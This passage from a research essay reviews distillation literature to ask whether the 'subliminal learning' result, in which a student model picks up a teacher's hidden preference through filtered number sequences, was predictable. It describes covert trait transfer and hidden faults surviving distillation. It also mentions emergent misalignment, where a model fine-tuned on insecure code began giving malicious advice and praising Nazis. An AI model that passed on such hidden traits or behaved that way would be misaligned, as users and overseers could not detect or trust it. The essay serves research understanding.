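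Both sides in this exchange discussed students that did not share their teacher's weights. Engstrom and colleagues ruled out the possibility that a student was moving towards the teacher's weights, but the first-order argument later centred on that possibility.

### Traces of a single training example

Privacy research showed that soft labels can reveal much smaller details about a teacher, such as whether a particular picture was in its training data. *Students Parrot Their Teachers* (Jagielski, Nasr and colleagues, 2023) found that this is possible even when the labels are for other images. Some researchers had hoped that distillation would protect confidential training data because the student never sees it, but the paper showed that this protection is limited.

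In one case, the teacher's predictions for ten other images were enough to tell whether it had been trained on a picture of a red parrot with 73% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. Only two of the ten images showed birds. Most of the others had similar red tones, and training on the parrot had made the teacher rate them as slightly more bird-like. One picture had thus changed the teacher's predictions for images that seemed unrelated to it. Security researchers also knew that hidden faults in a teacher can survive data-free distillation.

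### Language models trained on one another's text

Shimabucoro, Ruder and colleagues (2024), in *LLM See, LLM Do*, studied what language models pick up from text written by other models. They had LLaMa2-7B and Mixtral-8x7B answer 52,000 everyday requests, none chosen to bring out a particular attitude, then fine-tuned these two models and LLaMa2-13B on each set of answers. As in the number-sequence experiment, the students learned from sampled tokens.

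Training changed the students in many ways that general tests of ability would not reveal, but often did not make them more like their teachers. LLaMa2-7B wrote more than twice as much after training on Mixtral's answers, and so did Mixtral after training on LLaMa2-7B's, so imitation of a wordier teacher cannot explain both increases. Measures of toxic language rose by at least 8% in five of the six pairings. Shimabucoro and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning may have weakened the models' earlier safety training, in which case the teacher's own toxicity contributed little to the increase. Some students became less socially biased after training on a more biased teacher's answers.

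The clearest sign of inheritance came when models chose the better of two answers. After training on another model's text, a student agreed with that model's choices up to 13.2% more often. Students also came to favour answers written by models from their teacher's family. LLaMa2-7B chose Mixtral-type answers 2.3 percentage points more often after training on Mixtral's text, and Mixtral chose LLaMa2-type answers 4.4 points more often after training on LLaMa2-7B's. Nobody removed signs of the teacher's style from the text, so the students may simply have come to prefer a style they had practised.

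Each of the two teachers also taught a copy of itself, so those pairs shared a starting point. Those students changed less. But neither teacher had received a prompt or extra training to set it apart from its copy, so the copy had no special trait to acquire. The experiment would have been much closer to the later one if the experimenters had first told the teacher to love owls.

### A planted spelling error

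Mason-Williams and colleagues directly tested the transfer of one chosen habit, but they published in October 2025, after Cloud and colleagues, so their result is not a precedent. Their teacher was a small language model that predicts one character at a time, trained on Shakespeare's plays with every "the" changed to "tha". The students started from the teacher's initial weights and trained on normally spelled text, with targets that combined the correct next character and the teacher's soft label.

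The experimenters then counted how often each model completed "th" as "tha" or "the". Student figures are averages over ten runs.

| Model | "tha" | "the" |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 454 | 285 |
| Control trained without a teacher | 105.9 | 665.1 |
| Student, 10% weight on soft labels | 106.0 | 675.5 |
| Student, 50% weight | 199.1 | 583.4 |
| Student, 90% weight | 436.2 | 343.6 |

The controls' 105.9 is probably due to words such as "that". At the highest weight, the student made the error almost as often as its teacher.

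The loss explains the pattern. With a weight of α on the soft labels, the student is in effect training towards the target

(1 − α)y + αp

where y is the correct character and p is the teacher's distribution. Suppose the text continues with "e" but the teacher gives "a" a probability of 0.6. The target for "a" is then 0.06 at a weight of 10% and 0.54 at 90%. The training text never contains the error, but the soft label does at every "th". In this respect the experiment resembles the one in which Tang and colleagues left the word "bear" in the loss, and it does not show that a habit can pass through outputs unrelated to it.

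### The combination that nobody had tested

By July 2025, researchers had separately observed most features of the number-sequence result. Students had inherited narrow properties and had learned from unrelated inputs and from hard labels. Some had started from the same pretrained model as their teacher, as the BERT copies of Krishna and colleagues did. None of these experiments combined giving a teacher one specific trait, removing the tested behaviour from its sampled outputs, and training a copy of its base model on those outputs.

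| Work | What the student took on | Training inputs | Labels | Shared starting weights | Tested outputs in the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hinton and colleagues, missing digit | Recognition of 3s | Other digits | Soft | No | Yes |
| Krishna and colleagues | A whole language task | Random words or Wikipedia text | Soft or top choice | Yes, in many tests | Yes |
| Goldblum and colleagues | Robustness | Ordinary images from the task | Soft | No | Yes |
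| Ilyas and colleagues | Image recognition, robustness | Altered images, many apparently mislabelled | Hard | No | Yes |
| Wallace | Digit recognition | Pictures of clothing | Top choice | No | Yes |
| Abnar and colleagues | Inductive biases | Examples of the task | Soft | No | Yes |
| Ojha and colleagues | Blind spots, invariances, biases | Ordinary images from the task | Soft, plus correct answers | No | Yes |
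| Jagielski and colleagues | Traces of single training examples | Other images | Soft | No | Yes |
| Shimabucoro and colleagues | Preferences between answers | Everyday requests | Sampled tokens | Only where the teacher had no special trait | Not filtered out |
| Number-sequence experiment | One preference | Requests for numbers | Sampled tokens | Yes | No |

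## Should researchers have predicted the number-sequence result?

Researchers could reasonably have predicted only parts of the result. Anyone who knew the distillation literature in mid-2025 had good reason to expect that a prompt about owls would leave traces in a model's number lists. But they had little reason to expect that a student trained on those lists would start naming owls, and the literature mostly suggested that a shared base model would not matter.

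A result can be predictable in three ways. It may follow from premises known at the time, even if nobody derived it. Published work may have made it likely enough that a well-informed reader in June 2025 should have bet on it. Or someone may have said beforehand that it would happen. The number-sequence result consists of five claims, and they don't all meet the same conditions.

| Claim | Could someone have derived it? | Did published work make it likely? | Did anyone forecast it? |
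|---|---|---|---|
| A teacher's outputs on unrelated inputs carry information about it | Yes | Yes | Yes, in general terms |
| Sampled tokens carry enough of this information | With unlimited data, but not for 10,000 lists | Unclear | No known forecast |
| A narrow trait passes through data that does not express it | For linear models | Yes for soft labels, unclear for sampled text | No known forecast |
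| The trait appears in outputs the student did not train on | Only that the student should not move the wrong way | No | No known forecast |
| Transfer is far stronger between copies of one base model | Only by assuming the other four | No, most of it pointed the other way | No known forecast |

### Unrelated outputs carry information about the teacher

A network uses the same weights for every input, so training that changes its answers about animals will almost always change its number probabilities too, at least slightly. A prompt can also change these probabilities without any training, because the model takes the prompt into account each time it writes a number. The probabilities would stay exactly the same only by coincidence, but this argument doesn't establish how much they change.

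Experiments had shown that such differences could be large enough to teach a student a whole task, as in Nayak and colleagues' work with noise and Wallace's with pictures of clothing. In June 2025, Behrens and Zdeborová drew on results of this kind, including those of Nayak and colleagues, to suggest in *Dataset Distillation for Memorized Data* that distillation may depend less on realistic inputs than on whether the student can infer the teacher's function from the labels. Stanton and colleagues had made a similar point in 2021, when they wrote that, in theory, a student that matches its teacher on more inputs of any kind is more likely to match it on other inputs.

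Researchers also had reasons to doubt that the preference would transfer. The teachers in these experiments had learned an entire task, whereas a prompt about owls changes one preference. Stanton and colleagues also found that the theory worked poorly in practice. When they rotated, flipped and recoloured the training images, a student with its teacher's architecture agreed with the teacher on only 60% of the images it was training on. This shows that a student can have difficulty using the information, but it doesn't show that the information is missing. Anyone with an open model could have checked whether the information was there by comparing the model's number probabilities with and without the prompt.

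### Sampled tokens carry enough of it

The mathematics supports the claim that researchers should have predicted the result. On average, a sampled token gives the same gradient as a soft label, so with unlimited data, training on either should have the same effect. By 2024, researchers were also routinely training language models on text sampled from other models.

Even a small shift in probability can be easy to detect. In the earlier example, a prompt about owls raises the probability of 482 from 0.10 to 0.12. Each draw then adds an average of 0.0021 to the log-likelihood ratio in favour of the prompt. If each of 10,000 lists supplied one such draw, the total would average 21. That corresponds to odds of more than a billion to one, so an observer who knew both distributions would almost certainly detect the prompt.

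A student has a harder task than this observer because it isn't given the change to test for and has to find it by gradient descent. Hu and colleagues later showed that Llama teachers' numbers contained usable traces of the prompt, although ordinary students learned almost nothing from them. As of mid-2025, nobody had published measurements of how far a prompt about owls shifts number probabilities, either.

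The closest experimental evidence could easily have misled a reader. Behrens and Zdeborová trained small transformers on addition modulo 113, where the answer is the remainder after dividing the sum by 113. The teachers saw 3,830 of the 12,769 possible sums, and some stopped training before learning the general rule, so they had mostly memorised their answers. The students learned from soft labels for some of the memorised sums and were tested on the others. At temperature 10, they recovered many of the unseen answers, and all of them when trained on enough sums. At temperature 0.1, where a soft label is almost the same as the teacher's top choice, the students' results no longer depended on which teacher they had.

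Behrens and Zdeborová did not test randomly drawn labels like those in the number-sequence experiment. Their paper was therefore no evidence against transfer through sampled tokens, though readers might naturally have concluded that hard labels remove this kind of leak. The paper also gave no indication of whether 10,000 lists would be enough.

### A narrow trait passes through data that does not express it

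Students had already inherited their teachers' blind spots and biases from ordinary images. Behrens and Zdeborová showed that even arbitrary facts could pass from teacher to student. In their simplest demonstration, a teacher memorised points on a plane, each randomly labelled with one of three classes, so one point's label gave no clue to another's. The students trained on 60% of the points and then classified the rest. Students that saw only the class labels got about 30% right, roughly what guessing would give, while those that saw the teacher's soft labels got about 50%.

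Behrens and Zdeborová also worked out how much data a student needs, for linear classifiers, to recover the teacher completely, including everything the teacher has memorised. Zhao and Zhong now cite Behrens and Zdeborová's paper alongside Cloud and colleagues' as evidence of hidden transmission through distillation.

Researchers also knew that language models can pick up facts that their training data only implies, an ability called out-of-context reasoning. Hadley and Gultepe cite a 2024 study of it and class the number-sequence result as another case. The comparison is loose, because the training data in out-of-context reasoning contains indirect observations of the fact, and nobody has found any about owls in the number lists.

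Another paper, *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote and colleagues, June 2025), suggested the opposite. The team, which included Cloud, studied abilities that a model has but no longer shows. They trained a small model on English and Korean, then suppressed its Korean with standard "unlearning" methods. A little fine-tuning brought the Korean back, so the ability was still there. They then distilled the suppressed model into a student with random starting weights. This student regained Korean much more slowly, in some cases almost as slowly as a model that had never seen any.

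Lee and colleagues concluded that distillation passes on the desired behaviour while "leaving undesired capabilities behind". A reader could reasonably have expected a hidden preference to be left behind too. But their student started from random weights and would have had to learn a whole language, Korean, whereas a student trained on number sequences starts with its teacher's weights and already knows about owls.

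The published evidence therefore made it likely that soft labels could pass on some traits that the data didn't express, but it left open whether a preference chosen by the experimenters could pass through sampled text.

### The trait appears in outputs the student did not train on

Researchers could have worked out part of this claim long before 2025, because the first-order argument needs only a linear approximation, the chain rule and an inner product. The argument gives a reason to expect that training on numbers is more likely to push the student towards owls than away from them.

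By mid-2025, researchers also knew that narrow fine-tuning can change a model's answers to unrelated questions. 80,000 Hours' *Owain Evans on emergent misalignment, evil AI personas, and subliminal learning*, a 2026 interview with one of Cloud's co-authors, describes the best-known case. A model fine-tuned to write insecure code also began to give malicious advice and praise Nazis, an effect called emergent misalignment. But writing insecure code is itself a kind of bad behaviour, so its connection with malicious advice is easier to see than any connection between numbers and owls.

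The first-order argument is consistent with an effect of zero, so a researcher who knew it could still have expected the student's preference to stay the same. It also assumes a single small step with full soft labels and no filtering, while the number-sequence experiment uses filtered samples and many steps.

A more basic problem is that the argument about moving towards the teacher's weights makes no prediction for the main version of the experiment. The prompted teacher has exactly the same weights that the student starts with, so its displacement D is zero. The argument can be adapted if the prompt acts roughly like a vector added to the model's activations. Blank and colleagues found in 2026 that this is a fair approximation for many animal prompts, but in 2025 it would have been a further assumption.

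Researchers could have found the effect much earlier with a simple experiment, such as the digit classifier with auxiliary outputs. Evans points out in the 80,000 Hours interview that transfer occurs even in tiny networks of a kind that researchers studied 50 years ago. Researchers working on data-free distillation missed the effect because they tested students on the same outputs the students were trained on.

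### Transfer is far stronger between copies of one base model

Extrapolating from the older work on data-free distillation would have led to the wrong prediction. Most students in that work had their own random starting weights, and often a different architecture from the teacher's. Based on that, a researcher would have expected a Qwen teacher's preference for owls to transfer to a Llama student through number sequences too. The first experiments largely failed to find such transfer, and later ones usually found only a weak effect.

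Stanton and colleagues had tested whether giving the teacher and student the same initial weights improved fidelity, and found that it did not. To discount that result, a reader in 2025 would have had to distinguish outputs included in the loss from outputs left out of it, without having seen an experiment that made the distinction necessary.

Lee and colleagues did provide a hint that the starting weights mattered. In one experiment, two students learned to match a teacher that had never been trained on Korean. One student started with random weights, and the other started as a model that already knew Korean. Both ended up matching the teacher's outputs almost perfectly, but only the student that had known Korean relearned it quickly. A student's abilities therefore depended on its starting weights as well as on the outputs it learned to match.

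Lee and colleagues also varied the starting point by degrees. They took the model with suppressed Korean, shrank its weights, added random noise and distilled the original suppressed model back into the damaged copy:

θ = (1 − α)θ_suppressed + αβN

Here N is random noise, β sets its scale, and α sets how much of the original is lost. The higher α was, the more slowly the student regained Korean, and the difference was already noticeable at α = 0.2. In a repeat of the experiment that suppressed multiplication and division instead, α had to be at least 0.55 for a meaningful improvement. In both cases, though, the student was keeping an ability it already had, and nothing had passed to it from the teacher.

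A better argument for expecting the base model to matter is that a student can use an arbitrary link between owls and numbers only if it shares that link with the teacher. But this argument assumes that the trait transfers at all. Hadley and Gultepe add, citing work from 2020, that networks must start out very similar to develop similar internal structures, unless training on similar data produces those structures anyway. Researchers could have done all of this reasoning before July 2025.

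Evans uses the same argument in reverse. Models from different companies train on similar text, so they should have learned most of the same associations. If a Llama model trained on numbers from a GPT model that prefers owls doesn't pick up the preference, the numbers probably don't carry an ordinary meaning that both models have learned.

### Surprise and hindsight

Authors who call the result surprising often also describe it as distillation. Blank and colleagues call it a "surprising property of distillation". Hadley and Gultepe, who also put "distillation" in their title, say the result is surprising mainly because the numbers seem meaningless. These descriptions are consistent because "distillation" describes how the student trains without specifying which of the teacher's traits it will acquire.

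Chauhan and Shah make the stronger claim that every distillation pipeline rests on the assumption that a model's outputs can pass on only what they explicitly contain. This plausibly describes much engineering practice, since developers who filter a teacher's answers usually rely on the filter to remove whatever is harmful, but it describes the research poorly. Chauhan and Shah cite Hinton and colleagues' original distillation paper for the assumption, yet in that paper a student learned to recognise 3s from soft labels for other digits.

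Scientific American's *Student AIs pick up unexpected traits from teachers through subliminal learning* recorded some early reactions while Cloud and colleagues' paper was still a preprint. Cloud compared a network to pushpins joined by strings, where pulling one string closer to its position in the teacher brings others along. Merve Hickok, who heads the Center for AI and Digital Policy, suspected instead that the filter had missed some references to the trait. Cloud replied that even the model that wrote the numbers did no better than chance at telling which ones went with a trait. More than a year after the preprint, Evans still said that nobody really knows why a preference for owls affects a model's choice of numbers.

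People's memories of what they expected are weak evidence of whether a result was predictable. Researchers who announce a result have a reason to call it surprising, and others may find it obvious once they know it. The researchers who discovered emergent misalignment partly avoided this problem by describing the experiment to other researchers before publishing, without revealing the outcome, and asking them to predict it. The respondents did not expect the result, though Evans describes the survey as small.

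When people on Twitter then said they had expected it all along, Evans could point to the survey. Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *On Emergent Misalignment* (2025) that most of them were misreporting what they had previously thought. There seems to be no similar survey about the number-sequence result, so nobody can say with confidence what distillation researchers would have predicted.

Later explanations can also make a result look more predictable than it was. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, found that answers tend to be more malicious the closer the question is to the fine-tuning data in the base model's internal representation. The average rank correlation between distance and malice was −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. This helps predict where emergent misalignment will appear, but the researchers already knew it existed. Blank and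 colleagues likewise already knew that preferences could transfer when they used steering vectors to predict which animal preferences would.

Readers can also easily judge each of the five claims separately and forget that the result required all of them. Suppose a well-informed reader in June 2025 had given them probabilities of 95%, 60%, 60%, 30% and 50%, in the order of the table, each assuming the earlier ones were true. Only one of these invented figures is below 50%, but multiplied together they give the whole result a probability of about 5%.
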